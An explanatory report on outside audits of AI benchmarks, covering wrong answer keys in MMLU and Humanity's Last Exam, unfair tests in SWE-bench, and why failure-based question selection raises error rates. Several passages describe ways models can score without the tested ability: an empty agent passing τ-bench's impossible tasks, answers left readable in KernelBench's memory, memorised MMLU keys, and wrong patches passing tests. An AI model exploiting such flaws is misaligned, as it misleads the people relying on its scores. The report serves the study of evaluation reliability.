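# Outside audits of AI benchmarks and evaluation datasets: what they found and what they imply for dangerous-capability tests

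## What a benchmark consists of and what counts as an outside audit

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and regulators have started to use them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the EU AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. Researchers were using benchmarks long before chatbots. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the deep-learning boom to a 2012 result on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, where a neural network beat the other programs by a wide margin.

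A benchmark's scores can be no better than its items and scoring rule. People who had no part in building the benchmarks keep finding faults in both, such as wrong answers in the key, tasks that nobody could pass, and questions that the models had already seen. They can find these faults because many benchmarks are public. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system are often secret, so outsiders mostly have to infer whether those tests contain similar errors.

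### From prompt to score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the recorded one. Exact matching was the most common metric, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks. In 17.1%, a language model judged at least some of the answers. Four in ten benchmarks used multiple choice for at least some items.

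A multiple-choice benchmark item might be "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. A script puts the question and options into a prompt, with an instruction to reply with one letter. Code called a parser extracts a letter from the model's reply, and the grader (whatever decides pass or fail) compares that letter with the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark treats as correct. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

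Even this short process can go wrong in several ways. The question may be ambiguous, as with "which gas do living things need?", which has more than one defensible answer. Someone may have typed the wrong letter into the answer key. The parser may find no letter in the reply "Nitrogen, at about 78%", or it may take the first capital that stands alone and read "A quick check gives B" as A. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3%. The model may also have seen the question and its answer in training, in which case the score is misleading even if every step works as designed.

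A coding task has more parts. The standard example is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers keep shared code. The model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request from a real user) and a snapshot of the project's code. It has to produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one must be a "fail-to-pass" test, which fails on the old code and passes with the original programmer's fix. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the patch has not broken anything that worked before. An issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the model's score is the percentage of issues it resolves.

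Jimenez and colleagues started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 Python projects and kept 2,294. Their mechanical filters required that the project had accepted the change, that the change resolved an issue and touched the test files, that the software installed without errors, and that at least one test went from fail to pass. None of these filters checks whether someone who has read only the issue could know what the tests require. This matters because the original programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, not to judge every possible fix.

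*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) sorts task errors by whether they arise in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation. In an instruction error, the prompt leaves out something the grader requires, such as the order in which to sort some records. An environment error is a conflict between the prompt and the machine on which the model works. In the paper's example, the prompt tells the model to inspect a project's history with the program git, which isn't installed. Evaluation errors include wrong answer keys and bad tests, such as a test that rejects correct output because it lacks a line break at the end. Plain question-and-answer items have almost no environment in which errors could arise. The scheme doesn't cover a model's prior exposure to a task, since that depends on the model's history as much as on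 the task.

### Four kinds of flaw

A *label error* is an item whose recorded answer is wrong, or which has no single correct answer. If the answer key lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that answers Canberra gets a *false fail* (a correct answer scored as wrong), and a model that answers Sydney gets a *false pass* (a wrong answer scored as correct).

A *broken task* is one that a correct solution can fail, or an incorrect one can pass, because of its instructions, environment or tests. For example, a task might ask for a function to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. Correct solutions fail if the test calls the function by a name that the prompt never gave, and a function that always returns zero passes if the test tries only 32 degrees. Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect solutions could pass in τ-bench, where an agent (a model that acts through tools) handles requests from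 airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid it, and the agent should recognize this. The benchmark counted an empty reply as a success on those tasks, so a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent running on GPT-4o.

*Contamination* is a model's exposure to test items or their answers, in training or during the test. If the temperature exercise and its solution were on a tutorial site included in the training data, the model could reproduce the solution from memory. The grader would be right to pass it, so this is not strictly a false pass, but the pass wouldn't show that the model can solve such exercises. A model that has memorized a wrong answer key can also get false passes, for example by answering "Sydney". Exposure during the test is rarer, but Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench,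 a test of writing code for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where a model's program could read them.

A *shortcut* is a cue that lets a model score well without the ability that the item is meant to test. For example, if the right option in a quiz is nearly always the longest, a model can learn to pick the longest. Here again, the model's answers are correct but are poor evidence that it has the ability. Zhu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any fault in the setup that produces a false positive, so their shortcuts include some of what this report calls broken tasks.

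The score alone can't distinguish contamination from shortcuts, but testing on new items helps. If the same quiz-writer produces a hundred new questions, a model that memorized the old ones should do worse, while a model that picks the longest option should do as well as before.

### Early findings, 2018 and 2021

The classic demonstration of shortcuts comes from natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid online workers a premise and had them write one hypothesis of each type. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing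 the most common label, and about 53% of MultiNLI. It could do this because workers often wrote "nobody" or "never" to make a contradiction, and replaced "dog" with "animal" to make something that followed. One of the best models of the day scored 93.4% on the SNLI items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The team stressed that no single item was incorrect; the problem was the distribution of items. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently found the same thing, with a hypothesis-only model that beat guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only baseline.

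Three years later Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, counted label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Their method, confident learning, uses a model's predicted probabilities on items it was not trained on to estimate how often an item with recorded label *i* has true label *j*. The cases where *i* = *j* give the share of correct labels, so the share of errors is ρ = 1 − Σᵢ p(recorded = *i*, true = *i*). The program flags that share of the items, starting with those where the model's probability for another label most exceeds its probability for the recorded one. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item (or a random sample of them in the two largest sets), and an item counted as an error if fewer than three backed the recorded label. On average, reviewers confirmed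 51% of the flagged items as errors. The error rate averaged 3.3% across the ten sets, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.12% in QuickDraw (sketches). ImageNet's 50,000 validation images had 2,916 errors, or about 6%. These figures are lower bounds, since nobody reviewed the items that the program did not flag. Correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image set, did not change how models ranked, but on corrected ImageNet labels a small model, ResNet-18, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabeled items rose by 6%.

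### What counts as an outside audit

An *outside audit* is a check of a benchmark's items or graders by people who did not build it and do not answer to its builders. The word "audit" usually means something more formal. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reserve "third-party audit" for work by ostensibly independent parties engaged to do it, and note that academics and journalists who scrutinize a system unprompted are not conventionally counted as auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) accepts journalists and non-profits as third-party auditors if the organization under audit has not hired them. The definition here is close to the second usage, and excludes even honest contractors whom the builders pay to check their items.

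An outside audit of a benchmark also has a different object from the audits that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes, in which independent experts would verify AI companies' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. The paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work. It also recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. That danger does not arise when someone downloads a public dataset and reads through it, because they have no client. Other interests do arise, however, and several cases are hard to classify under the definition.

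*A laboratory audits a test that its own models take.* Researchers at Princeton and Chicago built SWE-bench. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), OpenAI later had professional developers vet its tasks, with three annotators per task, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. This was an outside audit because OpenAI had not built SWE-bench and did not answer to its builders, but OpenAI still had a stake in the result. A laboratory gains by removing unfair tasks that its models fail, but not by removing tasks that they pass undeservedly, so such an audit is likely to be better at catching false fails than false passes. OpenAI afterwards found fault with SWE-bench Verified and stopped using it. That was a builder's recheck, because the company was judging its own selection of tasks, even though the issues and tests came from elsewhere.

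A builder's recheck of its own set is never an outside audit. Wang and colleagues report that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, proposed fixes to 22 of the tasks. Such admissions are good evidence that errors exist, because builders have little reason to invent faults in their own work, but they don't show whether outsiders would have found the errors. Teams that include both builders and outsiders are harder to classify. Samuel Bowman helped build SNLI and also co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gururangan, so the study of SNLI by Poliak and colleagues is more clearly an outside audit.

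A firm that sells a competing benchmark or a data-cleaning tool still counts as an outside auditor, even though it has a commercial interest in the result. Northcutt and Athalye both listed an affiliation with Cleanlab, which shares its name with the error-finding software they used, and a high error count helps sell such software. The remedy is to examine the errors themselves, which Northcutt and colleagues published for anyone to browse. They also reported that nearly half of the program's flags were false alarms.

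A bug report from a user who had no part in building the benchmark is an outside audit of one item. It can show that the item is wrong, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many other items the user read and found correct.

An audit still counts as outside when outsiders use an AI agent to examine the benchmark. Wang and colleagues, at Duke, Together AI and Stanford, had Claude Opus 4.7 examine tasks from 168 benchmarks. The definition depends on the people involved, so the auditors are the researchers who ran the agent and published its findings. Whether those findings are right is a separate question that requires human checking.

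A benchmark used to judge whether an AI system is safe is one kind of *safety artifact*, meaning any product of AI safety work that others may rely on. Other kinds include system cards (developers' published accounts of how they tested a model), risk reports, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and results from interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

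A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its items can go wrong in all the ways described above, but here a false fail makes a model look safer than it is. If the items are secret, an outsider needs the builder's permission to read them. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. An audit is less independent if the auditor can publish only what the builder approves.

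## Wrong answer keys in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have used to report their language models' performance. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from formal logic to virology, and each question has four options and one recorded answer. Graduate and undergraduate students helped collect the questions from free online sources.

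In 2023 the YouTube channel AI Explained tested its own prompting system, SmartGPT, on MMLU and found questions that no system could answer properly. Some lacked necessary information, apparently because someone had copied only part of the original. Others had ambiguous options or the wrong answer in the key. A commenter in an online discussion of the video said that almost all datasets have label noise (wrong or disputed labels). The commenter estimated very roughly 10% for multiple-choice language datasets from paid online workers, and guessed 1 to 2% for MMLU. The video doesn't refute that guess because it includes no count of the good questions.

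In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated how many MMLU questions contain errors. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and traced questions to their original source where they could. More than 9% of the questions they checked had an error. The estimated rate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%, or about 900 questions.

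The two figures differ because the subjects differ in size. A sample with 100 questions per subject gives a small subject as much weight as a large one. A stratified estimate corrects for this by weighting each subject's error rate *eₛ* by its share of all the questions. The overall rate is Σₛ (*Nₛ*/*N*) × *eₛ*, where *Nₛ* is the number of questions in the subject and *N* is the total in the benchmark. Suppose one subject has 200 questions and a 40% error rate, and another has 1,800 questions and a 5% error rate. Equal samples from each would show 22.5% errors, but only 170 of the 2,000 questions, or 8.5%, have errors.

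Even the lower figure for MMLU is three to six times the commenter's guess. The gap may be partly because Gema and colleagues counted badly worded questions as well as wrong keys.

### Five kinds of error in MMLU

The annotators checked every item in the same order, starting with whether the question made sense. If it didn't, they recorded *bad question clarity*. One econometrics item begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16" but doesn't include the equation. If the question was clear but the options were not, they recorded *bad options clarity*. Several college chemistry questions spanned more than one line in the original source, and the extraction process turned part of the question into option A and dropped the real option D.

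An item with a clear question and clear options can still have *no correct answer*. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may have happened when someone cut a five-option question down to four and removed the right one, as if a question asking for the largest planet left out Jupiter. Other items have *multiple correct answers*. One formal logic item treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both mean "F and L and not C".

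The last category is *wrong ground truth*, where exactly one option is correct but the answer key lists a different one. In one virology item, the answer marked correct is that sending the American army to West Africa would prevent Ebola outbreaks.

Some items are hard to classify because their answers depend on an unstated assumption. The professional law questions assume American law, and a lawyer elsewhere could defend a different option. For a question about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013, the annotators found one source that agreed with the key and another that conflicted with it. Some machine learning questions came from old quizzes, and the field has since changed.

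### Why virology had the most errors

In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had an error. About 30% of the questions had a wrong answer key, and about 15% were unclear. Error rates in all other subjects were much lower. Logical fallacies had 26%, college chemistry had more than 20%, and several others, including formal logic, had more than 10%.

The wrong keys were often on easy questions, such as one that asks for the description of a pandemic. A question-writer's own mistakes would probably fall mostly on the hard questions. Gema and colleagues therefore suspect a fault in how the questions and answers were extracted from their source, which in most cases was the textbook *Human Virology*. A single extraction fault can spoil dozens of answers. This remains an inference, because MMLU's builders documented little about how they assembled the answers.

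Other experts might change virology's 57% error rate by several points, but they would be very unlikely to bring it down to MMLU's average. Three annotators independently labeled questions in five of the error-prone subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*), where *pₒ* is how often two annotators agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On whether a question had any error, kappa was 1.0 in formal logic, 0.95 in college chemistry and 0.67 in virology. If two annotators each mark 57% of the questions as faulty, they would agree by chance about 51% of the time, so a kappa of 0.67 means they agree on about 84 questions in 100.

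A wrong key should lower a capable model's score, and in most subjects models did score lower on the faulty items. In professional law and formal logic, however, they scored about as well on the faulty items as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the models had memorized MMLU's answers. The law scores could also have arisen without memorization. If an item's only fault is that it doesn't say it concerns American law, a model that assumes American law will match the key without having seen it. This explanation is less plausible for formal logic, because correct reasoning gives no basis for choosing between two equivalent formulas.

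Gema and colleagues released their annotated questions as MMLU-Redux, which labels the type of each error. Users can drop the faulty questions, which changes how models rank in the subjects with the most errors. However, MMLU-Redux covers only about 40% of MMLU. Some of MMLU's errors also remain in MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark that other researchers built partly from MMLU's questions.

### How the builders of Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

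By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU. Since around 6% of the benchmark's questions had errors, those errors may have accounted for a large part of the answers still marked wrong, and the score was no longer much use for telling which model was better. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, give these high scores as their reason for building a harder test. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran the project, and MMLU's first author, Hendrycks, was a senior author of the paper. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest ask for a short exact answer.

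Contributors submitted a question, its answer and a written solution, called the rationale. Software then put the question to several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and another model compared their replies with the contributor's answer. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The builders logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

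Next, reviewers with graduate degrees read the questions in their field and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews, and in a second round organizers and reviewers approved the best questions. But reviewers did not have to fully verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, and they concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. Since HLE questions typically require graduate-level expertise or very specialized knowledge, five minutes would often be too short to check an answer.

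An honest mistake could easily get through this procedure. Suppose a chemist wrongly believes that a reaction yields product X and writes a question about it. Every model answers Y, which is correct, so the software records that they all failed and the question goes forward as a hard one. The reviewer sees a clear question, a short answer and a plausible explanation, and approves it. The chemist may then win money for it, because the organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

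To catch errors, the builders audited two samples of 300 questions before release and used what they learned from the first to remove or revise similar questions elsewhere. After release, they offered rewards for reports of major errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full.

### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an outside audit of part of HLE. It had tried its own agents on the chemistry and biology questions and found some of the recorded answers puzzling. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse used an agent called Crow and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only questions in those subjects against published research. About half of the answers had support in the literature, about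 20% were "nuanced" (the verdict depended on interpretation), and 29 ± 3.7%, or roughly 93 answers, conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers.

One question FutureHouse criticized asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of it, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that some chemists doubt whether such a reactive element counts as noble. Papers on the noble gases found on Earth do not include it. A model that names a naturally occurring gas is therefore marked wrong, even though that is a sensible reading of the question.

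Another question asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert interpret the American pharmacy standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that an ampule's contents should be used immediately. They also found presentation slides that are easy to misread and may be the source of the key's answer.

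A third question asks which of several foods adult snakeflies have been seen to eat, and the listed answer is nectar. According to the rationale, several papers have recorded this, but FutureHouse found none. It did find a study of stomach contents in the wider insect group that includes snakeflies, which reported aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. Failing to find a paper is weaker evidence than finding one that contradicts the answer, and a contributor who specializes in insects might know of an observation that a search would miss. Still, HLE's guidelines call for answers that experts accept as unambiguous, and this one doesn't meet that standard if an expert who looks for support can't find it.

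FutureHouse blamed the wrong keys on the builders' demand for questions that models fail, which it argued had encouraged trick questions, some so convoluted that they confused their own writers and reviewers. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, which The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* identifies as HLE Bio/Chem Gold. FutureHouse had an interest in the outcome, because wrong keys lowered its own agents' scores and the audit showed off what those agents could do. But any chemist can check the examples it published.

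### What the builders' figures measure

Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They had reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions again, as FutureHouse had proposed, and they reported an "expert disagreement rate" of about 18%. This rate measures something narrower than a corrected error rate, though some readers have quoted it as one.

| Estimate | Questions | What counts against a question |
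|---|---|---|
| 29 ± 3.7% (FutureHouse) | HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions | The answer conflicts with peer-reviewed literature |
| 25% (Phan and colleagues) | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert reviewer dissents |
| 18% (Phan and colleagues) | The same questions | Experts disagree with the answer under a process with several reviewers and a reply from the question's author |
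| 15.4% (Phan and colleagues) | A sample of 300 from the public set | Experts disagree with the answer after a reply from the question's author |

The 25% and 18% come from the same reviews, so the seven-point gap comes entirely from the counting rule. Phan and colleagues say that in several cases one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper, that confirmed the recorded answer. A rule that counts every dissent would mark such a question as wrong. This problem grows with the number of reviewers. If three reviewers each mistakenly object to 3% of sound questions, independently of one another, almost 9% of sound questions (1 − 0.97³) will draw at least one objection.

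Phan and colleagues describe the one-dissent rule as close to FutureHouse's method. If so, their 25% should be compared with FutureHouse's 29%, and the two nearly agree, since 25% is just below the 25.3% lower bound of FutureHouse's interval. In that case, most of the apparent dispute over whether the error rate is 18% or 29% is about how much weight to give a single expert's objection.

The remaining difference may come from the standard the reviewers applied. Phan and colleagues told their reviewers that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, so an answer can be correct even if it would be a poor reply to an open question. They also say that HLE deliberately includes knowledge from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search often couldn't confirm. Both points could justify some of the answers that FutureHouse rejected, but neither does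 much to justify the answer to the ampule question, which depends on a published standard that anyone can read. The two groups of questions also differ slightly, because the builders' review included health.

There are also reasons to think 18% is too low. The question writers took part in the review and had an interest in defending their work. A writer who knows a narrow field far better than the reviewers may also persuade them when wrong. The benchmark's builders, who had the most to lose from a high figure, ran the review and reported the result.

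HLE's builders compared their rate with those of other expert-level benchmarks and noted that doctors often disagree about complex health questions. But when competent experts can't agree on an answer, a grader can't safely enforce one, so such questions count as label errors here. Even the lowest estimate of the share in dispute, 15.4%, would be about 385 of HLE's 2,500 questions. It is also higher than the best model score in the paper's own results table, 13.4%.

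Phan and colleagues announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly in response to reports of errors. The original 2,500 questions remained the standard set, and the paper about them came out in *Nature* in January 2026 (University of Sydney, 2026).

### HLE-Verified

A month later, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including some from the team that develops its Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a check of all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle 689.

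In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale separately. Several strong models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then weighed both kinds of evidence and accepted a question only if they saw no problem with its wording or answer and no serious risk of ambiguity. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for each faulty question that seemed fixable. They corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer, and tried to keep what the question was meant to test. Reviewers at Alibaba chose between the proposals or combined them.

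The other 73% of HLE is not necessarily wrong. The team restricted repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought reviewers could check a correction objectively. It placed questions in more subjective fields in the uncertain group, and some of those will be good questions that nobody on the team was qualified to judge. Ten of the 19 types of defect on the team's list concern only the rationale, which HLE's grader does not receive, so a question with a muddled explanation and a correct answer still scores models fairly.

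The change in scores gives a better idea of how many questions had errors that mattered. Zhai and colleagues found that eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on HLE-Verified than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. If those questions accounted for the whole gain, they would make up between 18% (7 ÷ 40) and 33% (10 ÷ 30) of the benchmark. This estimate is rough because other changes to the set could also have moved the average. But the range includes FutureHouse's figure and the builders' 18% and 25%, even though those covered only a few subjects.

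Alibaba's team did not build HLE, so this was an outside audit, but Alibaba develops models that are scored on the test. Using model output as evidence also carries a risk. If reviewers favor answers that several models agree on, the revised key will match the models' usual answers, and scores will rise whether or not the new answers are right. Zhai and colleagues say that model output was only supporting evidence and that experts made the final decisions. They also published a record of what they changed in each question and why, so others can check whether the experts relied too heavily on the models.

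### Why selecting for failure collects wrong keys

HLE had a higher error rate than MMLU even though its questions came from experts and went through more review. Harder questions are harder to check, which must explain some of the difference. HLE also accepted only questions that models had failed, which would have raised the error rate even if contributors had been no more careless than usual.

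Suppose someone starts with 10,000 questions, of which 500 (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models "fail" 95% of these because a correct answer doesn't match the key, and pass the other 5% because they make the same mistake as the question-writer. So 475 questions with wrong keys survive a filter that keeps only the questions models fail. The number of sound questions that survive depends on how good the models are.

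| Share of the 9,500 sound questions that models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys as a share of the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,600 | 475 | 6% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 475 | 20% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 475 | 71% |

If models fail 20% of the sound questions, a fifth of the new set has wrong keys, four times the original rate. If they fail only 5%, half of the set has wrong keys. The original error rate is the same in both cases. Better models remove more of the sound questions by answering them correctly, but a correct answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong, so that question stays in the set.

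In general, the share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is θ = π*c*/*f*, where π is the share of wrong keys before filtering, *c* is the share of those wrong keys that survive the filter, and *f* is the share of all questions that survive. In the second row, *f* is 2,375 out of 10,000, so θ = 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.2375 = 0.2. The error rate rises whenever the filter removes a larger share of the sound questions than of the faulty ones.

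About 13,000 questions emerged from HLE's 70,000 attempts, so *f* is roughly 19%. If 5% of the attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those got past the models, about 26% of the 13,000 questions would have had wrong keys before any person reviewed them. This is only an illustration, because the true starting rate is unknown and some of the attempts were probably revised versions of the same question. But it shows that contributors could have made mistakes at a lower rate than the one in MMLU and still left the reviewers with wrong keys on about a quarter of the questions.

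Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on photographs from ImageNet. Two separate teams have relabeled its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply any filter to the original labels and count how many of the remaining images were mislabeled. By the more recent relabeling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among the images that a single classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. By the older relabeling, that last figure was 69%.

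Guo's results also show that the worked example is too simple in assuming that 95% of the wrong keys survive however strict the filter becomes. The ImageNet figures imply that ResNet-50 failed on about 63% of the wrongly labeled images and 20% of the correctly labeled ones, while all 66 classifiers failed on about 21% and 1.7%. Many wrongly labeled images drop out as the filter gets stricter, because with 66 classifiers there is a good chance that at least one will reproduce the wrong label. But the correctly labeled images drop out faster, so the error rate among the survivors rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time their number halved.

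Only 11% of the images that passed the filter were what someone building a hard benchmark would want: correctly labeled pictures of a single object in which no classifier identified anything present. Guo compares a strict filter to an error detector whose output people keep instead of throwing away. The comparison is apt because Northcutt and colleagues treated a model's disagreement with the recorded label as a sign of error, and HLE's builders used a similar signal to decide which questions to include.

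Guo's measurements come from photographs rather than exam questions, so they don't show what share of HLE's errors came from the filter. A direct test would compare the answer keys of questions that models failed with those of questions that the builders discarded because models answered them correctly. The size of the effect varies even among image sets. A curve that Guo fitted to ImageNet predicted the results for new groups of classifiers to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but was off by about 10 points on CIFAR-10, a simpler set of images, and on a newer collection of ImageNet-style photographs.

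Selecting items that models get wrong does not always produce a benchmark with a high share of wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard contains images that one model misclassified in every one of 324 zoomed crops. Its creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet Guo found that 32% of the images taken from ImageNet still had no correct label. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier got wrong, but one annotator, checking blind, judged only 10% of its labels wrong, no higher a share than in ImageNet itself. Part of the difference may be that ImageNet-A uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When Guo applied the same filter to ImageNet, restricting the categories in this way weakened the filter's effect on the share of wrong labels. But people also reviewed the images that passed ImageNet-A's filter and kept only clear pictures of a single object. A person can do that for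 a photograph in seconds, whereas checking the answer to a typical HLE question means working through the solution.

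## Broken tasks in SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench grades a model's patch by running software tests on it, not by using an answer key of the kind that caused trouble in MMLU and HLE. In principle, this lets it accept any correct fix, even one that looks nothing like the original. But each task's tests check for one programmer's fix, so they can reject other correct patches. They can also accept wrong ones. Auditors have found both faults in SWE-bench and its two successors, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

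### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

To resolve an issue on GitHub, a programmer opens a pull request, which proposes a fix to the project's code and adds new tests for it. Other programmers may discuss the proposal and ask for changes before they accept it. SWE-bench gives the model the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, the discussion in the pull request, or the original fix, which researchers call the gold patch.

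OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that one function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. A reasonable programmer might make the setting work, or remove it. The scikit-learn programmers instead kept it and added a warning, shown to anyone who used the setting, that it did nothing and would be removed in a later version. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the programmers had settled in the pull request, where the model couldn't read it. A model that made the setting work would fail, and so would a model that guessed a warning was needed but worded it differently.

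The test worked well for its original purpose. Its author already knew the fix, so checking for an exact message caused no problems. The test became unfair only when a benchmark used it to grade a model that hadn't seen the fix.

### The 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track what its models could do, but suspected that some of the tasks were impossible. In 2024 it had 93 software developers experienced in Python examine 1,699 tasks, randomly chosen from the 2,294. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings, so one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

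The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as having unfair tests. Together with a few other faults, this removed 68.3% of the tasks. Since the first two shares add up to 99.4%, at least 31% of the tasks must have had both faults. This overlap is unsurprising because both faults often come from the same mismatch between the issue and the tests. The scikit-learn test, for example, would be fair if the issue had mentioned the warning. About 540 tasks remained. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

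The one-objection rule makes these shares higher than a majority vote would. If three developers each flagged about 32% of tasks independently, 68.3% of tasks would receive at least one objection (1 − 0.682³ = 0.683). OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous, but accepted losing some good tasks to be more confident in the rest.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) later applied a stricter standard of proof to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding models that also grades patches with fail-to-pass tests. The auditors counted a test as unfair only if they ran a valid alternative fix and the test rejected it. They found unfair tests in 1,091 tasks, or 48%. AI models wrote the alternative fixes and judged whether they satisfied the issue, and in 128 cases only one of the two model families upheld the verdict. Without those cases the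 figure is still 43%. SWE-Gym's tasks are not SWE-bench's, but the result makes it hard to attribute the 61.1% solely to overly strict reviewers in 2024.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% on the original. To check whether the filter had simply removed the harder tasks, OpenAI compared scores among tasks that the developers had judged equally difficult. Scores rose within each level of difficulty, which would not have happened if the filter had only shifted the mix towards easy tasks.

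### Wrong patches that pass

The developers who reviewed the tasks in 2024 rated how severely each test wrongly rejected good solutions. They had no similar scale for tests that accept bad solutions, only a free-text field where they could mention other major problems. The review therefore did much more to remove false fails than false passes.

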